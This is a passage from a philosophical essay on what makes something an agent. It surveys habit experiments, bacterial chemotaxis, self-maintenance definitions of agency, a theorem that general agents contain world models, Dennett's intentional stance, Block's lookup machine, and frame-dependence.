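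Later attempts were no more successful. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* (2019) reports that five times as much avoidance training produced no more habit, though all the training took place in one session. Pool and colleagues ran Tricomi's comparison at several laboratories, with a preregistered analysis plan, and found that both groups reduced their pressing by similar amounts. Gera and colleagues tested volunteers in a brain scanner, as Tricomi had, and got almost the same result.

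But Pool and colleagues also found that most people in both groups had not adjusted their pressing at all, and that a minority produced the average effect. They suggested that one day of the task might already be enough to create a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think it more likely that these people still wanted the snack. A volunteer who is full may be happy to earn food and save it for later. So they replaced the food with money, and devalued one outcome by turning it into a loss. Among 107 students, extra training again made no difference, but this time most stopped responding for the outcome that cost them money. Those who seemed to act from habit were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. The researchers also reanalysed the data from the two earlier studies, and found that whether people kept pressing was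 likewise related to how well the devaluation had worked.

This is a good reason to doubt that one day of key pressing creates a habit, but it doesn't show that people have no habits. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes volunteers who had to switch between two sets of learned responses. Those who had overtrained on one set tended to slip back into it when they answered within about half a second to a second, but the tendency had largely gone when they took two and a half to three seconds. People may well form habits in the laboratory and override them when they have time. Alternatively, laboratory training may be too short and too unlike daily life to create them, as *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) argues.

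The contingency test hasn't settled the matter. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) found no sign of habits after three days of training and attributed this to the test's lack of sensitivity. That explanation assumes the volunteers had formed habits. Other work suggests that three days can be enough, but the result would have been the same if no habits had formed.

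### Is a habit a lapse of agency?

A woman sets out for the supermarket on a Saturday morning and, at the usual junction, turns towards her office. She doesn't want to go to the office and would say, if asked, that this road doesn't lead to the supermarket. The turn fails Heyes and Dickinson's test, as the overtrained rat's presses do.

She still seems to have been an agent at the junction. She was guiding the car throughout, since she steered round the corner and would have braked for a cyclist. She also kept the capacity to act on her beliefs and desires, and will use it as soon as she notices where she is. The same applies to the volunteers who slipped at half a second and recovered by three seconds. If a habit were a lapse of agency, they would have lost and regained their agency several times a minute.

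The turn itself does count as an action by Dretske's test. The sight of the junction triggers the turn because, on hundreds of weekdays, that junction was where the road to the office began. What her perception indicates therefore helps explain her movement, as with the bird and the butterfly. A habit can thus be an action on Dretske's account but not on Heyes and Dickinson's, because Dretske's test does not require the meaningful state to be about the outcome.

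She lost one kind of control over one movement. That could amount to a lapse of agency only if the loss were general. If a rat's every behaviour became habitual, nothing it did would depend any longer on what it expected or wanted. On an account that requires goal representation, the rat would no longer be an agent, however active it looked. Dretske could still count it as one, as long as it had learned its habits. There is some reason to think such a rat is possible. De Wit and colleagues note that lesion studies in rodents suggest that goal-directed and habitual control depend on separable systems in the brain, so damage to one might leave the other working.

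### Working out what would happen otherwise

Contingency degradation depends on comparing what happens if the rat presses with what happens if it doesn't. *Agency as a functional kind* makes a similar comparison central to agency, which it identifies with the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. It calls this ability "super-explanatory", meaning roughly that the ability accounts for the other features agents typically share. Habits pose no problem for this definition because it refers to an ability, and the woman at the junction was able to work out where the road led even though she didn't do so.

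Passing the contingency test does not prove that a rat has this ability. The rat might keep a running record of how closely its rate of pressing correlates with the rate of food, and press less when the correlation weakens, without working out what would happen if it stopped. The devaluation test is better evidence, because the rat has to connect the lever with a pellet that isn't there.

The definition also includes some unexpected systems, such as the heating controllers in some large buildings. These use the weather forecast to simulate the next few hours under different settings, then choose the cheapest setting that will keep the rooms warm enough. Unlike an ordinary thermostat, such a controller models the outcomes of its possible actions. Since the definition is meant to cover artificial systems, its defenders can accept that the controller is an agent. But then agency begins where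 Rosenblueth and colleagues saw only an increase in complexity, and it is unclear why this increase matters more than others.

A more basic difficulty is that the ability in question is to model the outcomes of one's *actions*, and actions are what an account of agency is supposed to explain. If we say "outputs" instead, a program that calculates how far a river will rise if it opens a floodgate would count as an agent, even if it has no tendency to prefer one level to another. Besides a model of outcomes, an agent needs something that makes one outcome its goal.

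### What a general agent must know about its world

Some researchers doubt that capable behaviour requires models. Rodney Brooks, who built robots that moved around without a map, argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that a robot can keep looking at it instead of consulting an internal copy. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that limits this approach.

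The world in this setting has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see the current state and can get from any state to any other. Taking an action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the workshop and then finding an engineer, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent is a policy, meaning a rule that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. Its failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible policy. If δ is 0.2, the agent's chance of success for every goal up to depth *n* is at least 80% of the best achievable chance.

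The proof shows how to extract a world model from such an agent by giving it goals and watching what it chooses. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70% of the time, and an investigator wants to find out this figure. She gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can press a red button and then push the door 100 times, succeeding if the door opens at most 50 times. Or it can press a blue button and then push the door 100 times, succeeding if the door opens more than 50 times. A competent robot presses blue. She then raises the threshold one at a time until the robot switches to red. This happens at about 70, so the robot's choices reveal the probability. She can repeat the procedure for every action in every state.

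If the true probability is *p*, the error in the estimate is at most

√[ 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For *p* = 0.5, δ = 0.2 and *n* = 51, this bound is about 0.11. With *n* = 201, it falls to about 0.06. Even for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 on goals of depth 401, the error is at most about 0.11. An agent therefore needs accurate information about the world to do even moderately well at long tasks.

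Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents trained in a random world with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply to them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents could handle deeper goals.

The original proof assumed that the agent sees everything relevant and never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions. An agent that sometimes chooses at random must still learn about its world, although the estimates are somewhat worse and the theorem for such agents requires a failure rate below one half. Cifuentes also showed that the agent doesn't need to be good at every goal of a given depth, and that far fewer are enough.

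This doesn't show that every agent has a world model. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent can only achieve goals concerning the very next step, even perfect performance reveals nothing about the environment's transition probabilities. The theorem shows what an agent needs in order to be general. It uses "agent" to mean anything with a policy, which includes a thermostat, so it doesn't settle what makes something an agent.

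The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the model. An enormous table listing the right response to every history and every goal would contain a world model in this sense, because an investigator could extract one from it. But no part of the table would have to represent a door or use an estimate of how often the door opens. Dretske would ask whether the agent chooses as it does because of what some internal state indicates, and the theorem doesn't address that. It also doesn't establish whether agents must represent their goals, because it assumes that the agent receives each goal as an input.

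### Bacteria without ends in view

The theorem gives no reason to expect a world model in a bacterium, whose goals are few and immediate. The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line for a while, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. It keeps a chemical record of conditions over the last few seconds and tumbles less often while they are improving, which on average takes it towards food. If the record represents anything, it represents the recent past, and nothing in the mechanism seems to represent reaching the food.

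*E. coli* cannot pass anything like a devaluation test either. The biochemist Julius Adler showed in 1969 that it will swim towards some chemicals that it cannot use as food. Yet many people would say that swimming is something the bacterium does, unlike drifting in a current. If they are right, an agent does not have to represent its goals.

One reply is that they are wrong. Heyes and Dickinson point out that sunflowers turning to the light and mimosa leaves folding at a touch are also easy to describe in terms of beliefs and desires. Such responses evolved to suit the places where they normally occur, so they look rational there even if no reasoning produces them. The test is to put the organism in circumstances its ancestors did not face, and Adler did roughly that with his useless chemicals. But this only shows that bacteria lack beliefs and desires, which few people thought they had.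 It counts against their being agents only if all agency is intentional agency, which is the point in dispute.

Another reply weakens the requirement instead of rejecting it. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, argues that animals can have reasons for acting on "islands of practical rationality", where a reason works in one context and the animal cannot carry it over to others. This lets animals without full conceptual abilities qualify. It probably doesn't help the bacterium, since Hurley still requires that the animal be able to make mistakes and that its reasons be coherent to some extent. One could weaken the requirement further and say that the bacterium's chemistry represents its goal simply by being set up to respond to improvement. But then a thermostat's dial also represents a goal, and the requirement no longer excludes much.

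Representing goals seems to make an agent more capable, and to be necessary for intentional agency but not for minimal agency. The rat that stops pressing for pellets that once made it ill can do something that the bacterium cannot, so they are different kinds of agent. But this answer doesn't distinguish the bacterium from the thermostat, since neither represents a goal, and most people who call the bacterium an agent don't want to call the thermostat one. Desmond and Huneman, in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, ask whether the agency of bacteria and plants is real or only a useful fiction. Anyone who thinks it is real has to distinguish bacteria from thermostats by something other than representation. One possible difference is that failure can harm a bacterium, which will starve if it keeps swimming towards useless chemicals, whereas a thermostat isn't harmed by heating an empty house.

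## Must an agent keep itself in existence?

Some philosophers and biologists think that bacteria have goals of their own and thermostats do not, because failure can harm a bacterium but not a thermostat. A living cell, unlike a rock, lasts only as long as it keeps doing certain things, so conditions can be good or bad for it and its efforts can fail.

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned this idea into a definition. They complained that earlier definitions used words such as "action", "goal" and "perceiving" without explaining them, which made it hard to tell whether a given thing was an agent. They proposed three conditions for agency, each necessary and together sufficient.

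### Being an individual

An agent has to mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to count them as one thing. The parts of a clock are at least joined together, but what belongs to the clock still depends on somebody's interest in telling the time. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end.

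Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down without the others. A bacterium is such a network, because its chemical reactions build the membrane and the membrane holds in the substances that the reactions need. A thermostat is not such a network, because its sensor and heater would stay unchanged for years if separated. The heater and the air conditioner that work against each other in one room are not individuals in this sense either, so there is no fact about whether they are really one system or two.

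### Being the source of the activity

Whether a system supplies the energy for what it does is not a good test of agency. Rosenblueth and colleagues used this test for active behaviour, and had to class a soaring bird as passive. Barandiaran and colleagues think a gliding bird is acting, because it steers on the wind with small movements of its wings. Statistical measures of whether changes inside a system lead to changes outside it don't work well either. Diving off a cliff is an action, unlike falling off it, but the two are almost the same physical process apart from a split second at the edge.

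What the diver does is change the terms on which she and her surroundings affect each other. In slightly simplified notation:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), during an interval *T*

Here *S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of its environment, and *Q* is a set of conditions on how they interact. In the first two equations, the system and the environment each change in a way that depends on both. In the third, which has no counterpart for the environment, the system's state changes *p*, some part of *Q*, during *T*. For example, a few muscle movements take the diver from standing on rock to falling through air. The system need not do this all the time, as long as it can and repeatedly does.

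A bacterium meets this condition by changing how often its flagella, the filaments that propel it, reverse their rotation. It is less clear whether the thermostat meets it. Switching on the heater seems to change how the device and the room interact, but one could also treat the heater's output as one more variable in an ordinary two-way exchange. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the choice between such descriptions is often up to whoever builds the model.

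### Having norms of its own

When someone has a Parkinson's tremor, their body is an individual and the source of the movement, but the tremor isn't an action. Barandiaran and colleagues explain this by saying that the tremor isn't governed by any norm. A norm is something a system can fail to meet, so the law of gravity isn't a norm for a planet. A norm also has to come from the system itself. A bacterium's need for food comes from its own organisation, whereas a thermostat's target of 20°C comes from whoever set the dial.

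The first five rows below are Barandiaran and colleagues' own verdicts, and the last applies their conditions to the thermostat.

| Case | An individual? | Source of the activity? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
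| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming up a food gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | Arguably | No | No |

The kitten is an agent in other respects. The definition applies to a system in a particular interaction, so the same animal can be the agent in one interaction but not in another.

The bacterium in the table swims in a way that depends on its metabolism. This matters because *E. coli* will also swim towards chemicals it cannot use. The full definition requires that a change in the interaction help to maintain some of the processes that make up the system. Swimming to a useless chemical maintains none of them, so on a strict reading the bacterium is not an agent while it does that. But the definition includes norms so that an agent can fail and still be an agent. It works better if it asks whether responses of that kind usually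 help.

Barandiaran and colleagues define agency more broadly than the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of their definition, which makes metabolism a requirement. Their definition covers any suitable network of processes, and they suggest that habits or patterns of brain activity might form one. They hold that being alive is sufficient for agency, at least where staying alive takes regulation, but not necessary.

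### Why self-production is not enough

A candle flame also keeps itself going, because its heat vaporises the wax and the burning vapour supplies more heat. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, asks how a bacterium differs from a flame or a hurricane, neither of which she would call an agent.

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as autopoietic, or self-producing. In such a system, a network of processes makes the components that keep the network going and set it apart from its surroundings. Di Paolo pointed out that a system could do this without being able to improve its situation. Suppose two cells can rebuild their membranes only while the sugar around them stays above 2 units, and the level starts at 10 and falls steadily. One cell carries on as before and dies when the level passes 2. The other detects the fall and swims away at 6, before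 it is in danger. Both cells produce themselves equally well at 6, but only the one that swims away treats 6 as worse than 10.

This cell has what Di Paolo calls adaptivity. In 2005 he divided an adaptive action into stages: the system senses a harmful trend, starts a mechanism to counter it, reverses the trend and switches the mechanism off. A candle flame running out of wax does none of this. Tomczyk explains that Di Paolo regards self-production as all or nothing but adaptivity as a matter of degree.

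Adaptivity looks much like a control loop that maintains the system's own survival. On this view, an agent needs both a control loop, which a thermostat has, and the ability to keep itself going, which a flame has, so neither of them is an agent.

### Eight criteria instead of three

In *Naturalising Agent Causation*, Potter and Mitchell (2022) ask whether a whole organism ever causes anything, or whether the real causes always lie in its surroundings, in one of its parts or in its smallest particles. They give eight criteria a system would have to meet to be a cause in its own right.

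| Criterion | What it requires | Among the three conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | A boundary, and a state out of equilibrium with the surroundings | Yes, individuality |
| Persistence | Lasting long enough to have effects | Yes, individuality |
| Endogenous activity | Starting things, and not only reacting | Mostly, source of activity |
| Holistic integration | Parts that constantly adjust to one another | Only implied |
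| Low-level indeterminacy | Physics at the smallest scale leaves the next state open | No |
| Multiple realisability | Many small-scale arrangements with the same effect | No |
| Historicity | A past that explains why the system responds as it does | No |
| Agent-level normativity | Things are good or bad for the whole system | Yes, own norms |

A bacterium's swimming is controlled by a chain from a receptor on the membrane to the flagella. The cell's metabolic state alters how this chain operates, and the cell also responds to acidity and temperature. Biologists often describe the chain as simple, but Potter and Mitchell argue that it looks self-contained only because experimenters hold everything else constant. This integration supports the idea that a movement belongs to the whole system to the extent that it depends on the system's other pursuits.

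Multiple realisability is less useful for distinguishing agents from other systems. Suppose a neuron fires when at least ten of its twenty inputs are active. There are 184,756 different sets of exactly ten, and the neuron fires whichever set is active. Potter and Mitchell would conclude that the higher-level pattern, rather than the particular inputs, makes the neuron fire. That seems right, but a thermostat also responds to a temperature that countless arrangements of air molecules could produce.

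The indeterminacy criterion is the hardest to accept. Potter and Mitchell think that the randomness in quantum physics leaves room for higher-level causes. But if physicists found a deterministic theory that fitted the same observations, bacteria would behave exactly as they do now, and it's hard to see why the theory would mean they aren't agents.

Historicity makes the biggest difference. On this view, food means something good to a bacterium because its ancestors did well by swimming towards it. Dretske required the individual to have learned such meanings, but Potter and Mitchell count natural selection as well. They would disagree with Barandiaran and colleagues about a bacterium identical to a normal one but assembled by lightning from chemicals in a pond. It would meet Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions for being an agent at once, since it would keep itself alive as well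 as any other bacterium, but Potter and Mitchell would have to deny that it was an agent at that point because it has no past.

### Moving the thing somewhere else

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, offer a simpler test. An entity passes if it could maintain itself and, where applicable, reproduce after being taken out of its place and put down at random within its biologically normal environment. If it could do so only after somebody fitted it back into one particular position, it is part of something larger, and any goals belong to the larger thing. An entity that passes is only a candidate for having goals, and Bourrat and Barron leave open whether it has them.

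A human gene fails this test because the cell would generally not copy it if it were moved to a random place in the nucleus, and might destroy it as foreign if it were moved outside the nucleus. Free-living cells pass easily. Many cells from animal bodies would survive for a time elsewhere in the body, and some would divide, but a long motor neuron would do neither. Tissues mostly fail, since even a skin graft dies unless it is connected to a blood supply. Flatworm tissues tolerate rearrangement better. Organs fail because they also need a blood supply. Most whole organisms pass, and so do many insect colonies. For example, honeybee colonies survive when beekeepers move their hives, which they do routinely.

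Whether a system passes depends on which environment one chooses. A chromosome fails if the environment is the cell, but arguably passes if the environment is only the nucleus. Some retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome, carry the instructions for all the proteins they need, while others pass only if the environment already contains those proteins. Bourrat and Barron concede that the choice is partly arbitrary. They compare it to a problem in probability, where a man's chance of reaching 80 depends on whether one counts him among men, smokers or mountaineers. They considered using one very broad environment for everything, but doubt this would be feasible.

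The problem is worse than these examples suggest, because an oak dropped on its side in the forest would die, much like an unconnected graft. A newborn baby left somewhere random in a town would also die, unless its normal environment includes somebody to look after it. But if we count the parent as part of the baby's environment, we could also count a surgeon as part of the graft's, and then the graft would survive too.

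### Self-sacrifice and sterility

Males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, mate so frantically that they develop anaemia and internal bleeding and die soon after the breeding season (DiFrisco and Gawne 2025, *Biological agency*). Males live longer if researchers stop them from mating. Since mating doesn't help to maintain the male, the 2009 definition seems to imply that he is the agent of his search for food but not of his mating. It would also seem to imply that a woman who runs into a burning house to save a child is not the agent of that action.

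Barandiaran and colleagues allow for norms that belong to psychological and cultural forms of life, so they could reply that the woman might be preserving herself as a parent. That reply doesn't cover the marsupial. Bourrat and Barron count reproduction as well as survival among an organism's goals, which would account for the male's behavior. But this weakens the original idea that a bacterium differs from a thermostat because its own existence is at stake, since the male ends his own existence by mating.

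It seems better to separate whether a system has goals from what those goals are. A system might need to keep itself in existence to have any goals, even if not all of its goals are about its existence. This view allows for the marsupial, the woman and people who work hard at something that benefits nobody. But self-maintenance then no longer explains which goals a system has, so something else must, such as its history or its representations.

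Sterile organisms are less of a problem, because Barandiaran and colleagues do not mention reproduction in their definition, and Bourrat and Barron's "where applicable" presumably allows a mule to count as an agent. Worker honey bees are a harder case for Potter and Mitchell, who hold that when single cells evolved into bodies, natural selection came to act on the body, so things are good or bad for the body and not for its cells. Most workers leave no offspring, so one could argue in the same way that things are good or bad only for the colony. Yet a worker finds its way home across miles of country, and it would be strange to deny that flying home is something it does. Barandiaran and colleagues expect agents to contain several levels of self-maintenance, one inside another, so a bee could be an agent and also part of a larger one.

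### Goals that somebody else has set

Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) argue in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* that when a machine seems to act, the agency belongs to the people who made it. Barandiaran and colleagues likewise say that a system is not a model of agency if it only satisfies norms from outside, for example by optimising a function that somebody else has fixed.

But where a goal came from cannot be the whole explanation, because natural selection gave the bacterium its goals and a night watchman gets many of his from his employer. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that social norms can come from outside the individual, who takes on the norm, succeeds or fails by it, and is affected by the result. The thermostat is not affected by the result, because the room's temperature makes no difference to whether it keeps working.

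Suppose somebody rewires a thermostat to run on a battery that charges only while the room is close to 20°C. Charging now depends on the room's warmth, the warmth on the heater, the heater on the switch, and the switch on the battery. Each of these processes would stop without the others, so they seem to form an individual. The device also has something to lose, since it will go dead if the room stays cold. Yet hardly anyone would say the battery had turned it into an agent.

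A defender could insist that an agent must rebuild its own parts, as a cell does. But that would exclude networks of habits, which Barandiaran and colleagues want to allow, and make it harder to count companies as agents. Tomczyk argues that groups, and people combined with machines, can meet the three conditions through their living members, without being alive as wholes. A defender could instead cite a footnote in *Defining Agency*, according to which the regulation must not be left to a subsystem with a fixed norm, such as 20°C. But animal reflexes seem to work in much that way, and Barandiaran and colleagues leave their status open. The rewired thermostat suggests that having something at stake is not enough for agency, unless one adds a requirement that many supporters would rather avoid.

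### Does biology need the idea?

DiFrisco and Gawne think that biologists gain nothing by calling organisms agents. In their view, the goals of organisms without complex nervous systems are just adaptations. Natural selection explains why organisms have them, and their mechanisms explain how they work. Saying that a wound heals because the organism has the goal of healing doesn't help predict when a wound will fail to heal. A known cluster of genes with two stable states accounts for *E. coli*'s switch to digesting lactose when glucose runs low, without any need to call the switch a decision. Some purely chemical systems also switch between states.

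They also doubt that anyone could test whether a whole organism causes what it does. An experimenter can alter a protein, or crush or move an entire cell, but cannot change the whole while leaving the parts alone. They say that an explanation of how cells maintain themselves need not mention agency.

The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, replies that they have mistaken a phenomenon for a theory. Photosynthesis is the phenomenon that light absorption and electron transfer explain, so it doesn't compete with that explanation. Ball argues that mechanisms likewise produce agency, and that natural selection has given it to organisms. Knowing that foxes evolved to chase hares doesn't tell us whether a tired fox with cubs to look after will chase a particular hare. A theory of agency would explain how animals settle such conflicts. Ball accepts that some enthusiasts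 have presented agency as an alternative to mechanism, and he doesn't defend them.

Ball's reply answers the charge that agency is unreal better than the charge that it is useless. Researchers can measure photosynthesis, for instance by the oxygen a leaf gives off, but they have no comparable measure of agency that everyone accepts. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* sets a higher standard by requiring that agency be indispensable to explanation.

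Bourrat and Barron take a middle position. They treat talk of goals as a useful shorthand that can suggest hypotheses, even about a heart, which is not a candidate for having goals. But it can also mislead. Biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve the queen, so they overlooked how much the workers collectively control her.

DiFrisco and Gawne may be right that experimental biologists could manage without the word, but the three conditions would still distinguish the bacterium, which regulates the conditions of its own existence, from the ordinary thermostat, which does not.

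### When self-regulation stops

If agency consists of adaptive self-regulation, a system remains an agent until that regulation ends, however narrow its goals are. A bacterium with little to do but find food is an agent, and so would be the woman with the orchard if she gave up everything except keeping herself fed and warm. A system can also pause its activity and remain an agent, because the definition requires it to regulate its interactions only at certain times. Dormant organisms are a harder case, because nearly every process in them has stopped.

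Agency could end before life does. A cell that could no longer respond to falling sugar levels, but went on repairing its membrane, would be alive without being an agent. The loss could also be gradual. A patient on a ventilator is not the agent of her breathing, because the machine does it for her, but her body may still be regulating its temperature and fighting an infection. As machines and nurses take over more of her functions, she is the agent of fewer of them. Potter and Mitchell treat their criteria for agency as matters of degree and expect the extent to which a system meets each one to vary over its lifetime, so they need not name a moment when agency ends.

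This fits cells better than it fits people. Someone in a deep coma may still regulate her blood and temperature, which makes her an agent on this view, although she does nothing we would ordinarily call acting. A hunger striker acts very deliberately, yet she refuses the food she needs to survive. Barandiaran and colleagues can explain the contrast if a person's habits and brain activity form a second self-maintaining network, in addition to her metabolism. A coma might then end this second agent while the metabolic one continues in the same body.

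## Is agency in the system or in the eye of the observer?

One observer might say that the patient in the coma used to be two agents and is now one. Another might say that there was only ever one agent, who is now unconscious. They could be disagreeing about a fact or just describing her differently. In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett tried to accommodate both ideas in his account of belief. He began with the observer and asked which methods of predicting a thing's behaviour work on it.

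### Three ways to predict behaviour

Dennett called these methods stances. From the physical stance, an observer predicts what a thing will do from its materials and the laws of physics, as a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, the observer assumes that the thing will work as designed. She can predict when an alarm clock will ring from its setting, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If the clock is broken or full of liquid helium, this method fails and she has to return to the physical stance.

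An observer who takes the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it has had the chance to learn, and what it ought to want, given its needs. She then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. A chess computer usually has many legal moves, but an opponent who assumes that it wants to win can ignore all but about half a dozen.

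The method is most impressive with people. In one of Dennett's examples, Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, and a listener can tell from her replies that the caller will be home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner and should pick up some wine. Anyone listening can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A physicist who wanted to predict this without mentioning beliefs or desires would have to calculate the car's whole route, including how it slows down at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision.

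Dennett claimed that to have beliefs is just to be a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. Since the stance treats the system as a rational agent, his claim also works as an account of agency. Dretske, and Heyes and Dickinson, wanted to know whether an animal's beliefs explain its movements, whereas for Dennett an animal has beliefs if crediting it with them predicts its movements well enough.

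The intentional stance works on dogs, fish and even clams, and to a small extent on thermostats. Dennett would grant a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, and even those have little content, because the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If it could also see people shivering, buy its own fuel and check the weather stripping, it would be much harder to use for anything but heating, and its states would be more clearly about heat. Dennett saw no exact point between the thermostat and a person at which real beliefs begin.

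### The lectern that wants to stay put

Dennett himself raised the objection that the intentional stance works on everything. If we suppose that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can correctly predict that it will stay put. He replied that the stance gives us no predictive power here that we did not already have, since we knew the lectern would stay where it was and invented a belief and a desire to match.

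This reply seems to make agency depend on what the observer knows. An engineer gains nothing by crediting a thermostat with beliefs, but someone who knows less about machines may gain a little. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who know so much physics that they can predict people particle by particle. They would not need the intentional stance to predict us, just as engineers don't need it to predict thermostats, so from their point of view we would apparently not be believers.

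Dennett answered that the Martians would miss a regularity, however well they predicted each case, unless they saw what different ways of doing the same thing have in common. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements, by countless other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective matter.

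Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, gave a better answer to the lectern example, one that does not depend on what anyone already knew about lecterns. One successful prediction counts for almost nothing, and the stance has to produce large numbers of them. If the lectern wanted to be at the centre of the civilised world, it ought to try to get back after porters carried it to a cellar, but it doesn't.

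### What makes a pattern real

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) explains what Dennett meant by calling such regularities real. It uses six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. The same program printed all six as five black bars on a white background, with different amounts of random noise. Describing a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A picture of perfect bars needs far fewer, because "ten black, ten white, and so on" covers everything. If nine dots are wrong, listing them adds about ten bits each, and the description still takes less than 200 bits. For Dennett, a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

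Even if a quarter of the dots are wrong, the bars still help shorten the description. Listing all 225 exceptions would take more than 2,000 bits, but a code that exploits the three-to-one ratio of correct to wrong dots needs only about 730, plus a few to describe the bars. The pattern is there even if nobody thinks of this code. Once half the dots are wrong, no code based on the bars does any better than listing every dot.

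Dennett pointed out that a description has to belong to a general system, and a system with a name for every possible picture of 900 dots needs names about 900 bits long. Calling one of the pictures "F" and sending just that letter therefore doesn't count as a shorter description.

Dennett extended the argument from patterns of dots to beliefs using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. In principle, someone could build a computer out of these cells and have it play chess. An observer could predict the grid's future by repeatedly applying the rule to trillions of cells. Or she could work out White's best move and predict that the computer will play it, which takes far less work but will sometimes give the wrong answer.

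Dennett therefore compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody can find a centre of gravity by cutting an object open, but it is a good way of describing real forces. He contrasted it with an equally well-defined but useless point, the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he had ever lost.

### The machine that looks everything up

Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that two systems could be such that they would behave alike in any situation, yet only one of them be intelligent, because of how they produce the behaviour. His example is a machine that holds typed conversations for up to an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side is sensible. When a person types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and copies out the next reply. Block concluded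 that the only intelligence involved is the programmers'.

The intentional stance would predict the machine's conversation as well as it predicts a person's, so Dennett seems bound to call the machine a believer. One of his two replies was that a theory of the mind need not cover things that are only logically possible, just as zoologists need not say what to call a shark born to a cow. Block's machine does seem to be such a thing, because if the person had only 1,000 remarks to choose from at each of 20 turns, the list would have to cover 10⁶⁰ conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

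Dennett's other reply was that looking up an answer can be intelligent. A ship's navigator uses tables that somebody calculated in advance. If Oscar Wilde had lain awake composing replies to things people might say to him, the jokes would still have been his. Likewise, somebody must have done the thinking that went into the machine's list.

This partly concedes Block's point. Wilde would have written his own replies, but the machine's came from its programmers, and Dennett admitted that inspecting such a device might leave us unsure who the intelligent agent was. Successful prediction can therefore show that an agent is behind the behaviour without showing that the agent is the system we are observing. To settle that, we would need to know something about the machine's history or internal workings. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues instead that the machine's linguistic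 behaviour, not its internal processes, reveals its lack of intelligence.

### Four choices

Dennett's observer chooses a stance. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that the observer must also make other choices before judging whether something is an agent. They start from the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, but treat having a goal and adapting behaviour to it as separate conditions, which gives four in total. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice. Together, these choices make up a reference frame.

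| Condition | What the observer must choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Where the boundary lies | A stick in someone's hand could count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings |
| Source of action | Which causal variables to include | A causal model can contain an agent with one set of variables and none with another |
| Goal | What counts as really pursuing a goal | A broken thermostat whose output never changes from 20°C could have the goal of setting the room to 20°C |
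| Adaptivity | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, but the rule itself never changes |

The argument about goals draws on a result from inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers use a program to infer a reward function from observed behaviour, meaning the score that the behaviour tends to maximise. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour, because no other behaviour would have scored higher. Researchers therefore can't determine a system's goal from its behaviour unless they add some further principle, such as a preference for simple goals.

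Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame. They argue for this philosophically and leave a formal proof to later work.

### Are the choices arbitrary?

They also call the choices arbitrary, which is a further claim. A train passenger can be moving relative to the track and at rest relative to her seat, so her speed depends on what we choose to measure it against. But once we have chosen, we can't make the speed whatever we like, and some facts, such as whether two trains collide, are the same whatever we choose.

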